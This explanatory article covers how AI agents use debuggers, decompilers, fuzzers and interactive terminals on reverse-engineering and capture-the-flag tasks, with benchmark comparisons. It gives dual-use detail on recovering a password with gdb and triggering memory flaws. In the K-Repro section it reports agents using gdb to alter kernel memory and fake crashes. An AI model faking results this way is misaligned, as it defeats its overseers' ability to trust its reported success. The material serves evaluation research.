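# Debuggers, disassemblers and interactive terminals as tools for AI security agents

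## What are debuggers, decompilers and fuzzers, and how does an AI agent use them?

Debuggers, disassemblers, decompilers and fuzzers are programs for studying other programs. Security analysts need them because companies usually keep the source code of commercial software and ship only a binary, a file of machine code that is hard for people to read. With these tools, an analyst can work out what a binary does, check it for malicious code, or find a flaw that an attacker could use. Since about 2024, researchers have been giving the same tools to AI agents, which are language models that issue a command, read the output and choose the next command. An agent's success depends on both the model and the tools, and measuring how much each contributes takes careful experiments.

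### From source code to binary

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for one kind of processor. The processor doesn't need most of what makes source code readable. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) that compiled files often lack variable and function names, have no comments, and keep only part of the type information (such as whether four bytes hold a number or four letters). Loops and if-statements become jumps from one address to another. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) describes how the compiler also replaces the named fields of a record with fixed distances in memory, so `customer.age` might become "the four bytes that start 24 bytes after this address". Compilers also rearrange code for speed, and may copy the body of a small function into every place that calls it,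 so that one function in the binary contains code from several functions in the source.

*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as a one-way process because many different source programs can compile to the same machine code. No tool can therefore recover the original source with certainty.

A compiler can store the names of functions and variables, called symbols, alongside the machine code. On request, it also adds debug information that links each instruction to a line of source code. Vendors often remove all of this before they ship, which leaves a stripped binary. In a database example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` become placeholders such as `sub_FFB80`, which is only an address with a prefix. Stripping obscures the code's meaning more than its structure. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), three language models graded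 the readability of decompiled code, and debug information left the grades for structure almost unchanged. Heavy compiler optimisation made the code much harder to read.

### A toy password checker

The small C function below stores a five-letter password in scrambled form and compares it, letter by letter, with what the user typed.

```c
const char stored[] = "ocrng";

int check_password(const char *guess) {
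    for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
        char expected = stored[i] ^ 2;   /* unscramble one letter */
        if (guess[i] != expected)
            return 0;                    /* wrong password */
    }
    return 1;                            /* right password */
}
```

The operation `^ 2` flips one bit of each letter's numerical code, which turns `o` into `m`, `c` into `a`, and so on. The password is "maple", which appears nowhere in the file.

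A disassembler translates machine code into readable processor instructions, roughly one for one. For this function, on an ordinary PC processor, it would print something like the following. The notes on the right are for the reader and are not part of the disassembler's output.

```
401136:  xor    eax, eax                       ; start counting at 0
401138:  movzx  edx, BYTE PTR [rax+0x402010]   ; fetch one stored letter
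40113f:  xor    edx, 0x2                       ; unscramble it
401142:  cmp    BYTE PTR [rdi+rax], dl         ; compare with the guess
401145:  jne    401157                         ; different: go to "return 0"
401147:  add    rax, 0x1
40114b:  cmp    rax, 0x5
40114f:  jne    401138                         ; not yet five: go round again
```

The numbers on the left are addresses. The short names are registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. Here `rdi` holds the address of the guess, `rax` counts the letters, and `rdx` holds the expected letter. The names `edx` and `dl` refer to the lower parts of `rdx`. The listing shows everything the processor will do, but nothing marks these lines as a password check, and a real binary has hundreds of thousands of lines like them.

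A decompiler goes further and reconstructs approximate C code. Hex-Rays, which works with the disassembler IDA Pro, and Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, are the best-known ones. According to Kohli and colleagues, such tools first disassemble the machine code, then convert the instructions into an intermediate form, trace how data and control move through it, and finally apply rules of thumb to guess the loops and types. For the stripped checker, Ghidra's output would look roughly like this:

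```c
undefined4 FUN_00401136(long param_1)
{
  long lVar1;

  lVar1 = 0;
  do {
    if (*(byte *)(param_1 + lVar1) != ((&DAT_00402010)[lVar1] ^ 2)) {
      return 0;
    }
    lVar1 = lVar1 + 1;
  } while (lVar1 != 5);
  return 1;
}
```

The decompiler has recovered the loop and the two outcomes, but not the original names. `FUN_00401136` and `DAT_00402010` are labels made from addresses, and `undefined4` means that the decompiler found a four-byte value but could not determine its type. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that such placeholders at least show where information is missing. Other errors are harder to spot. Here the decompiler has treated `param_1` as a plain number, when it is the address of some text. A reader who knows C can still see in a minute that the function compares five characters with five stored ones.

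A debugger runs the program under the analyst's control. The analyst sets a breakpoint, an address at which the program should pause, and during the pause can inspect registers and memory, then let the program continue or advance it by a single instruction. Suppose the analyst puts a breakpoint on the comparison at 401142 and types "mango" as the guess. The program pauses there three times, since the first two letters are right. At the third pause gdb, the usual debugger on Linux, gives this:

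```
(gdb) info registers rax rdx
rax            0x2                 2
rdx            0x70                112
(gdb) x/s $rdi
0x4052a0:       "mango"
```

The count starts from zero, so a 2 in `rax` means the third letter, which is `n` in the guess. `rdx` contains 112, the code for `p`, so `p` is the letter that would have passed. The analyst has read a letter of the password without understanding the scrambling. Two more runs, with "mapgo" and then "maplo", give the `l` and the `e`.

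The decompiled code shows that the loop ends after five letters, so the program also accepts "maplewood". The debugger session with the wrong guess "mango" couldn't reveal this, because a debugger shows only the instructions that a given run reaches.

Reading the listings is static analysis, which studies a program without running it. Pausing the program at the comparison is dynamic analysis, which studies it while it runs. Static analysis is quicker for a function this small, because the analyst only has to copy out the five letters at 402010, flip a bit in each, and read the answer. If the unscrambling took several hundred lines, most people would use the debugger. In practice, both analysts and agents mix the two. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, reviewed existing agents and found none that relied on dynamic analysis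 alone. Running an unknown program carries a risk that reading it does not, so analysts run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine.

### Fuzzers and symbolic execution

A fuzzer automatically runs a program on a large number of generated inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and build new inputs from those that reached new code.

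The toy checker shows why that record helps. Five lowercase letters can form 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, strings, so blind guessing would need millions of tries. But a guess that starts with `m` makes the program repeat its loop one more time than a guess that starts with `n`. A fuzzer that counts these repetitions can find the letters one at a time, in principle within 5 × 26 = 130 tries. But the right password doesn't crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer would try "maple" without reporting it, unless the tester had altered the program to crash on success.

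Symbolic execution finds an input by solving equations rather than by trial and error. The tool treats the five typed letters as unknowns, follows the code along a chosen path, and records the condition that each branch imposes. The path to `return 1` yields five equations (the first letter equals `o` with one bit flipped, and so on), and a solver returns "maple" at once. The difficulty is the number of paths. The checker has six, one for failure at each of the five letters and one for success. A program with $n$ independent yes-or-no branches can have $2^n$ paths, which is more than a trillion for 40 branches.

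### Finding out what a program does, and making a flaw do something

All of the work on the checker so far is reverse engineering, which means finding out what a program does from its compiled form. Binary exploitation means using a flaw in a program to make it do something its author never intended. If the program around the checker copied the guess into a space for sixteen characters without checking the length, a guess of two hundred characters would spill into neighbouring memory and probably crash the program. An input like that is called a proof of concept, because it shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can trigger it. Whether an attacker could also use the flaw to take over the program depends on what the extra characters overwrite.

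In reverse engineering, the program is usually running normally, and the analyst uses the debugger to pause it and read a value it has computed, like the `p` above, or see which branch it takes. In exploitation, the program has often just crashed. The analyst then wants to know which instruction failed, what the surrounding memory contains, and above all whether any register holds characters from the input, because that indicates how much control the sender of the input has. Modern operating systems also load a program at different addresses on different runs, so the analyst can get some of the important numbers only from the live process. Defenders need the same facts to decide which crash to fix first.

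### How an agent operates the tools

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes and sets its limits. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent in similar terms, as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and determines for itself how to reach a goal.

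In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox and adds the output to the record. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of turns or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, published the steps of one such run. They planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, in a copy of an open-source web server and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to find it. The model first searched the files for suspicious text and found none. It then listed the outside functions that each library calls and saw that one library calls a function for running shell commands. It used a disassembler to find which part of the library made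 the call, and a decompiler to read the backdoor itself. The run took less than five minutes. A symbol left in the library helped the model, however. The name of the function that made the call contained the words "debug header", which the model called very suspicious before it had read any of the code.

That agent typed its commands into an ordinary command line, as a person would. The alternative is a tool server, a program that offers a tool's functions to the agent as named calls. Most tool servers for this kind of work follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers such calls, a server first provides a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The model then picks one. A call to decompile the toy checker could look like this, with an invented tool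 name and without the metadata that the standard also requires:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "decompile_function",
    "arguments": { "address": "0x401136" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the decompiler and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
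        "text": "undefined4 FUN_00401136(long param_1) { ... }"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

A real reply would contain the full decompiled function instead of the dots, and the scaffold would pass it to the model. If the model had given an address outside the program, the server would have set `isError` to true and explained the problem in the text, so that the model could correct the address and try again.

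Tool servers exist for most of the programs that human analysts use. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) cites servers for Ghidra, IDA Pro, the decompiler Binary Ninja and WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger. Some scaffolds instead wrap gdb in a few commands of their own. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), an agent used a Ghidra server to decompile functions and rename them as it worked out what they did. Renaming makes up for some of the information lost in compilation. Once the agent has changed `FUN_00401136` to `check_password`, the new name appears wherever the program calls that function. The experimenters still steered the agent towards the disassembly, because they feared that the decompiler's mistakes would carry over into the agent's later decisions.

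### What a score measures

Experimenters need tasks with answers that a machine can check, and they mostly take them from capture the flag (CTF) security contests. The designer of a task hides a secret string, the flag, and whoever produces it has solved the task. With the toy checker, the flag could be "maple" itself. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file to submitting the flag, and describes CTF tasks as a useful stand-in for real work because they call on the same skills. It also warns that many old tasks have published solutions. A model may have read these in training and can then produce the flag from memory without any analysis.

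The usual score is the solve rate, the share of tasks whose flag the agent captured. Since agents behave differently from run to run, many studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If an experimenter makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. If two of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts miss both successes, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Pass@1 for the same ten attempts is 20%. Experimenters average these figures over all tasks. Comparing an agent with a debugger to an agent without one doesn't show whether the debugger helped if the first had five attempts and the second had one.

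An ablation isolates the effect of one component, such as a tool, by removing or replacing it and keeping everything else fixed. For example, the same model attempts the same tasks on the same budget with and without a debugger, and the difference in score is what the debugger contributed to that model on those tasks. Benkraouda and colleagues instead hold the scaffold and the tools fixed so that they can attribute differences to the model or to the way they prompted it. Keeping everything else fixed is hard. When *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) removed an agent's tool server and put all of the program's code into the prompt, the model no longer had to choose tool calls or recover from bad ones, but it also had less searching to do and saw the code in a different arrangement. Any of these changes could have affected the score.

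The distinction between model and tool matters most to people who test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop. The tools are therefore part of what these tests measure. If a model fails because the tester gave it no decompiler, the low score is falsely reassuring, since an attacker can install Ghidra for free in minutes.

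Evaluators try to avoid this through capability elicitation, which means running experiments to draw out what a trained model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute lists command-line access and agent scaffolds among its techniques. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability describes only a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited that capability. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation changed the results on certain agent tasks far more than a newer version of the model did.

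A high score can also make restricting access to the model seem more urgent than it is. If the score depends on a tool that experts spent months building for the test, the danger depends on who has that tool.

The backdoor tests by Grabowski and colleagues show both a limit of the tools and a limit of the model. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50 MB web server written in Go and then produced incorrect data, whereas the commercial IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and gave usable code. The researchers left Go programs out of the benchmark because a failure there would have reflected on Ghidra rather than the model. In a different program, written in C, the tools worked perfectly, but Claude Opus 4.6 made a mistake that a better decompiler would not have prevented. It found the function that held the backdoor and saw it start a command shell, then dismissed it as a normal feature of the software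 without checking where the command came from.

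## How does an agent operate a program that waits for input?

Most commands an agent runs exit on their own. `ls` prints a list of files and exits, and the operating system reports to the scaffold that the process has ended, so the output must be complete. A debugger gives no such signal, because after each command it prints a prompt and waits for the next one, with the program under study paused in memory. Many CTF tasks pose the same difficulty, because the agent must get the flag from a remote service that sends a question, reads the answer and sends another question.

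Suppose a scaffold runs each command in a fresh shell and gives it 180 seconds. Both settings appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools*, the documentation for the tools in Inspect, its evaluation framework. An agent that starts gdb on the toy password checker would get something like this:

```
$ gdb -q ./checker
Error: command timed out after 180 seconds
$ break *0x401142
bash: break: only meaningful in a `for', `while', or `until' loop
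```

gdb started normally, printed its prompt and waited for text that never came. The scaffold meanwhile waited for gdb to exit, and after three minutes it killed it. The agent's next command went to a new shell, where `break` has another meaning. If the agent had already paused the checker at an interesting point, the kill would also have destroyed the breakpoints, the registers and the memory.

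Keeping one shell alive between commands lets a change of directory carry over to the next call, but it doesn't solve the problem of programs that wait for input. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for the shell that developers connect to Claude, describes such a design. Because the shell never exits, the scaffold needs another sign that a command has finished. After each command it sends an `echo` that prints a unique marker, and it reads output until the marker appears. A program that waits for input blocks the session because the marker never arrives.

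Anthropic's minimal published code sends the marker command through the same pipe as the program's input. The toy checker would read `echo DONE_7f3a` as a password guess, reject it and exit, so the marker command would never reach the shell. Anthropic advises setting a deadline and, when it passes, killing the shell and everything it started, then opening a new one. In its list of limitations, it rules out any command that waits for input.

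Some developers tell the agent to avoid programs that wait for input. The prompt in *ReTerm* (2026), a study of how to train terminal agents to recover from failed attempts, allows one non-interactive command at a time and recommends a time limit on slow commands. An agent that needs a debugger can't follow that rule literally, and developers have found four ways to give it a debugger.

### Scripts that hold every command in advance

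gdb has a batch mode, in which it carries out a prepared list of commands and exits. An ordinary scaffold can run it like any other command:

```
$ echo mango > guess.txt
$ gdb -q -batch -ex 'break *0x401142' -ex 'run < guess.txt' \
      -ex 'continue' -ex 'continue' -ex 'info registers rdx' ./checker
Breakpoint 1 at 0x401142
Breakpoint 1, 0x0000000000401142 in ?? ()
Breakpoint 1, 0x0000000000401142 in ?? ()
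Breakpoint 1, 0x0000000000401142 in ?? ()
rdx            0x70                112
```

The third pause gives 112, the code for `p`, just as the live session did.

For a remote service, the agent can write a short Python program that holds the conversation. Here an invented service asks for a sum:

```
$ cat ask.py
import re, socket
s = socket.create_connection(("toy-service", 9000), timeout=10)
question = s.recv(1024).decode()
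a, b = re.findall(r"\d+", question)
s.sendall(f"{int(a) + int(b)}\n".encode())
print(question, s.recv(1024).decode())
$ python3 ask.py
What is 17 + 25? Correct.
```

In *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, one task had two network services, and agents usually connected to them with netcat. Netcat opens a raw connection, which is awkward for an exchange of several messages. One agent that could search the web looked up, on its own, how to talk to such services from Python and wrote a script instead.

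The drawback of a script is that the agent has to choose its commands before it sees any output. If the third pause shows something odd, the agent must edit the script and run everything again from the start. That takes milliseconds for the checker, but rerunning is a bigger problem if the program needs ten minutes to reach the breakpoint or the service generates a new secret for every connection.

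Scripts are still common. *D-CIPHER* (2025), a team of cooperating CTF agents, deliberately left out interactive tools. It gave its agents a command runner, a way to create files and a wrapper for Ghidra, which has no direct command line. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran Cybench with only a shell tool, a Python tool and a way to submit answers. An agent with a shell can still run gdb in batch mode if gdb is installed, so it may have used a debugger even if its list of tools doesn't include one.

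### Commands that start, feed and stop a program

A scaffold can also keep the debugger running in the background and give the agent a few commands for interacting with it. The best-documented set belongs to EnIGMA, a CTF agent by Abramovich and colleagues. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) list EnIGMA's commands in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They gave the same commands to agents working on CTF tasks, then trained other models on 486 of the successful attempts.

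| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `decompile`, `disassemble` | Print one function of a binary as C-like code or as instructions (`main` unless the agent names another) |
| `debug_start` | Open a debugging session on a binary, with optional arguments for it |
| `debug_add_breakpoint` | Set a breakpoint |
| `debug_continue` | Let the program run on |
| `debug_step` | Advance by a number of instructions, one by default |
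| `debug_exec` | Pass any gdb command to the session |
| `debug_stop` | End the session |
| `connect_start` | Open a connection to a server's address and port |
| `connect_sendline` | Send a line, with unprintable bytes written as hexadecimal codes |
| `connect_exec` | Run any other command of the connection tool |
| `connect_stop` | Close the connection |

With a version of the checker that takes its guess as an argument, a session in this style might look as follows:

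```
$ debug_start ./checker mango
$ debug_add_breakpoint *0x401142
Breakpoint 1 at 0x401142
$ debug_continue
Breakpoint 1, 0x0000000000401142 in ?? ()
$ debug_exec 'info registers rdx'
rdx            0x6d                109
$ python3 -c 'print(chr(109))'
m
$ debug_continue
Breakpoint 1, 0x0000000000401142 in ?? ()
```

Every line is a command that finishes, so the scaffold never hangs. The checker stayed paused while the agent used Python to look up a letter between two debugger commands. The agent can therefore choose each command after reading the previous output, which a batch script doesn't allow.

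*debug-gym* (2025), an environment for debugging Python code, works the same way. It provides the Python debugger as a tool that takes one command per call and keeps breakpoints between calls.

Models have to learn such commands, however, and Zhuo and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees they will use the commands regularly. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which trains agents without running any real programs, includes EnIGMA's commands in its simulated sessions, so a model can at least see them during training.

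Tools built for gdb and network connections also don't help with a database prompt. *SETA* (2026), a collection of training tasks for terminal agents, has general tools that can view, wait for, write to or kill any running program. If a command is still running when it times out, the scaffold keeps it running as a background session, so the agent doesn't have to predict which commands will block. This would have kept the gdb session at the start of this section running after its timeout.

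### A terminal that the agent types into

A pseudo-terminal is a software stand-in for a keyboard and screen. One end connects to the program and the other to the scaffold, which sends keystrokes and reads what the program displays. Many programs check whether they are connected to a terminal and behave differently if they aren't. For example, some show no prompt and some won't read a password. A terminal also gives certain keystrokes a special effect. Ctrl+C arrives as a byte with the value 3, which the terminal turns into an interrupt signal, whereas an ordinary pipe would pass that byte to the program as input.

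Many scaffolds get their pseudo-terminal from tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive in the background and lets other programs type into them. An agent can also use tmux directly from a shell:

```
$ tmux new-session -d -s dbg 'gdb -q ./checker'
$ tmux send-keys -t dbg 'break *0x401142' Enter
$ tmux send-keys -t dbg 'run' Enter
$ tmux send-keys -t dbg 'mango' Enter
$ tmux capture-pane -p -t dbg
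(gdb) break *0x401142
Breakpoint 1 at 0x401142
(gdb) run
Starting program: /work/checker
Password: mango

Breakpoint 1, 0x0000000000401142 in ?? ()
(gdb)
```

This works for anything a person could run in a terminal, with no special commands to learn. But the agent still has to work out whether a program has finished, because the screen doesn't show it. Terminus-2, a widely used scaffold, types all of the agent's keystrokes without waiting and then reads the new screen text once, according to *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026). The scaffold gets no exit code, the number that indicates whether a finished command succeeded or failed. It can run a separate command that returns an exit code, but that code applies only to the separate command.

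Developers use different rules for when to stop waiting and return the output to the agent. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, returns it once the screen has stopped changing, and its guide to interactive terminals sets that pause to three seconds. A silent program may be computing or waiting for input, and the screen looks the same in both cases. The scaffold in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) kills a command after 60 seconds without output, so it would also kill a debugger waiting at its prompt.

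Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool that avoids the guess. Pi, another coding agent, has an add-on that copies the design. According to the add-on's documentation, every command opens a session, and after a bounded time the call returns the output so far and a session number, which the agent can use to read more output or send more input. *Unified execution (#3288)*, the code change that introduced the tool in Codex, capped the wait at 60 seconds and the output at 128 KiB. Slow programs and programs waiting for input both keep running after the call returns, and the agent has to work out from the output which kind it has.

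OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* lists this tool as one that users can switch on or off. Inspect also gives users a choice, between a shell that starts afresh on every call and one that keeps its state. The UK AI Security Institute recommends the second for programs that need input or interruption. Two tests reported under the same agent or framework may therefore have used different terminals.

### A tool server that uses the debugger's machine interface

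gdb can also produce output meant for other programs. In this mode, which its manual calls GDB/MI, it labels every reply. A short session, with long replies cut at the dots, looks like this:

```
-break-insert *0x401142
^done,bkpt={number="1",addr="0x0000000000401142",...}
-exec-arguments < guess.txt
^done
-exec-run
^running
*stopped,reason="breakpoint-hit",bkptno="1",...
-data-evaluate-expression $rdx
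^done,value="109"
```

In gdb's machine interface, a line that starts with `^` is the result of a command, and a line that starts with `*` reports a change in the program under study. The scaffold no longer has to infer from a lack of output that the program has stopped, because gdb reports the stop and its reason. Few people would want to type commands for this interface by hand, so developers put a tool server in front of it.

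Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, built such a server for K-Repro, an agent that starts from a published security fix for the Linux kernel and tries to trigger the flaw that it repaired. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so K-Repro runs the unrepaired version in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can restart from a saved state. One server offers four groups of tools over MCP:

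- reading the kernel's source code;
- starting and restarting the virtual machine, and loading test programs into it;
- typing into its console, including signals that interrupt a running program;
- debugging, with calls for breakpoints, registers and memory, and one that passes on any gdb command.

Debugging a kernel adds a problem that the toy checker doesn't have. When the kernel reaches a breakpoint, the whole virtual machine stops, including its console. An agent that typed a command there would get no answer and might reasonably conclude that the machine had crashed. It might then restart it and lose the very state it had been trying to reach. K-Repro's debugging tools detect the breakpoint and block the console tools for as long as the kernel is paused. With invented tool names and a made-up kernel module, the effect would be roughly this:

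```
set_breakpoint("toy_write")         -> breakpoint 1 set
console_send("echo hi > /dev/toy")  -> sent
console_read()                      -> unavailable: kernel paused at breakpoint 1
read_variable("length")             -> 3
continue_kernel()                   -> running
console_read()                      -> $
```

The prompt also gives advice on time, such as setting short timeouts and avoiding searches through all of the kernel's memory.

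The agents used only a small part of what this interface offers. In 100 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, they set breakpoints in 62 and reached at least one in 59. They looked at variables about five times per task. But Pu and colleagues counted only three stepping commands across all the runs with that model and a second one. A batch script can also stop at a chosen point and print a few values, so a live session may have mattered less to these agents than its designers expected.

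Passing on raw gdb commands also let the agents produce fake crashes. In four cases they used gdb to change the kernel's memory or call its functions, and the researchers counted the resulting crashes as failures.

### What happened when Cybench replaced one-shot commands with a terminal

*Cybench* includes an early test of whether a live terminal helps. The standard agent ran each command to completion, while a variant typed into a pseudo-terminal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o attempted each of the 40 tasks three times, and the best attempt counted. They worked on whole tasks and also in a guided mode, where a series of smaller questions led up to the flag.

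| Model and mode | One-shot commands | Pseudo-terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole task | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 27.5% (11 tasks) |
| GPT-4o, whole task | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 10.0% (4 tasks) |
| GPT-4o, guided | 22.5% (9 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |

One model did better with a terminal and the other did worse. *Cybench* suggests that a terminal lets an agent do more but also adds complexity, which can hold a model back. The differences are small, though: Claude solved only one more whole task, and with three attempts per task, chance alone could produce that gain.

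The prompt required the agent to end each command with a newline, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one logged run, GPT-4o left it out, so the command did not run, and the scaffold reported that no output had arrived for 30 seconds. GPT-4o concluded that the environment was broken. It took eight more of its 15 allowed turns to add the newline, then left it out again. A scaffold that pressed Enter automatically would have prevented this, so the interface design caused at least some of GPT-4o's loss in performance.

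An interactive terminal let Claude 3.5 Sonnet stop a slow command and try another. On the hardest task, the model started scanning about 65,000 network addresses to find the task's server. After two turns with little progress, it pressed Ctrl+C, scanned ten addresses instead, found the server and connected. With one-shot commands, the same model lost 120 seconds to a similar scan and another 120 to a connection attempt. It did not capture the flag with either setup.

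Both models are more than two years old, and their results are weak evidence about current models. Newer comparisons tend to replace the whole scaffold. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), for example, compares several scaffolds on Cybench tasks with the same model and time limits. That is a fair way to choose a scaffold, but a difference in score could come from the prompt, the memory or the terminal.

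### How the failures look in a log

A reader can recognise most terminal problems from a few typical lines in a failed agent's log. Several of the signs below are messages that gdb prints.

| Failure | Typical sign in the log | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost state | `The program is not being run.` when the agent tries to continue; the shell is back in its starting directory | Keep the session alive, and report every restart to the agent |
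| Unread output | The answer to one command appears under the next | Read again until the prompt returns |
| Held-back output | Silence, then everything at once when the program exits | Turn off output buffering, or use a pseudo-terminal |
| Bad timing | `Undefined command: "mango".  Try "help".` | Wait for the expected prompt before typing |
| Missing Enter | Repeated reports of no output, whatever the command | Let the scaffold press Enter |
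| Control characters | Codes such as `\x1b[31m` in the text; a Ctrl+C with no effect | Strip the codes; send interrupts through a terminal |
| Paused display | `--Type <RET> for more, q to quit, c to continue without paging--` | Switch off paging in gdb |
| Flood of output | A note that the scaffold cut thousands of lines; the agent repeats earlier steps | Limit the output, or save it to a file and search that |

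The timing problem in the tmux session above arises because gdb and the checker read input from the same terminal. The word "mango" reaches the checker only if the checker is reading at that moment. If the checker has already stopped at a breakpoint, gdb receives the word and rejects it as an unknown command.

Buffered output is a harder problem to diagnose. Unless they are connected to a terminal, many programs store their output in a buffer and send it in large blocks. A service can then be waiting for a reply to a prompt that is still in the buffer. Zhuo and colleagues therefore had the services in their training tasks start through a small utility that turns buffering off.

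Limits on output vary widely. *SETA* removes colour codes and cuts anything past 1,000 characters, while *Unified execution (#3288)* allows about 130,000. At roughly four characters per token, one output of that length could take up more than 30,000 tokens of the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once. But a tight limit can remove the one line the agent needed. The Codex tool cuts the middle of the text and keeps the beginning and the end, where a command's error message often is.

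Newer models still get stuck. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports a run in which Claude Opus 4.6, working through Terminus-2, had its terminal blocked for 82 minutes. The agent was entering a script while an earlier one was still running. Its notes show that it couldn't tell whether the terminal was busy or still waiting for the end of the new script. It considered Ctrl+D, which marks the end of input, and Ctrl+C finally freed the terminal. In two other runs, Anthropic's agent Claude Code ended its own session. It told the system to kill every process whose command line contained a certain script's name, and its own process matched because its command line included the task description, which mentioned that script.

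If a shell exits while a command is running, the scaffold needs a way to handle the interrupted command. *BOXBOX* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own scaffolds, describes a shell that exited during a long software build. The original scaffold stopped with an error. The repaired version opens a new shell but doesn't repeat the command, because it may already have changed some files. In Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026), the developers interrupted tasks that added text to a file. Automatic retries left six duplicate additions per task, and keeping a record of completed steps reduced that to none. In a debugging session, a new shell restores very little, because the agent still has to restart the program and bring it back to the same point.

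## Did special tools raise the scores of capture-the-flag agents?

A debugging session that stays open between commands takes work to build, which is worthwhile only if agents solve more tasks with it. Since 2024, several teams have reported higher scores for agents with special tools, but most also changed the prompt, the number of attempts or the model. In the few experiments that added or removed tools and changed little else, scores differed by 0 to 14 points.

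### Project Naptime

In early work from Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime, a scaffold built to imitate how a human security researcher works. They tested it on two sets of memory-safety tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark.

In Meta's own test, the model received the source code of a small C++ program, which it could not run, and had to reply with only an input that triggers a flaw, without any written reasoning. In the "buffer overflow" tasks, the input had to overrun a block of memory so that the program printed a score it would never print in normal use. The best score Meta published for these tasks was 0.05 out of 1. In the "advanced memory corruption" tasks, the input had to crash the program, and the best published score was 0.24.

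Naptime gave the model four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of a function or variable and the places that refer to it;
- a Python tool, which runs scripts in a sandbox, for exact calculations and for building inputs;
- a debugger, which runs the program on a chosen input, stops at breakpoints and evaluates expressions there;
- a reporter, which submits an answer for automatic checking or gives up.

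With the source code at hand, the agent needed no disassembler or decompiler.

Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt with up to 20 attempts per task, so it is possible to compare the two setups at equal numbers of attempts. These are the scores for buffer overflows:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
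| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The headline rise from 0.05 to 1.00 compares a single attempt with many, but GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly even on a single attempt. With Meta's prompt, repeated attempts earned only half marks, and a model could get those by luck if its input's length fell within a four-byte range. A model that can run the program and do arithmetic in Python doesn't have to guess the length.

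The two smaller models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand suspect that small models can't reliably chain the tool calls a task needs. The prompt also limited their scores because it omitted that the task required exploiting a memory flaw. Adding one sentence with this information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with the same tools.

The memory-corruption results show more clearly how much of the gain had nothing to do with tools. A bad memory access doesn't always crash a program, so Naptime compiled the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops a program as soon as it detects one. Glazunov and Brand tried Meta's prompt with this option as well. They also found that many of the tasks had an unintended easy solution (an invalid character was enough to crash the program), and they repeated the tests without it. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the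 corrected tasks were:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.12 |
| The same with AddressSanitizer | 0.26 |
| The same with 20 attempts | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.55 |

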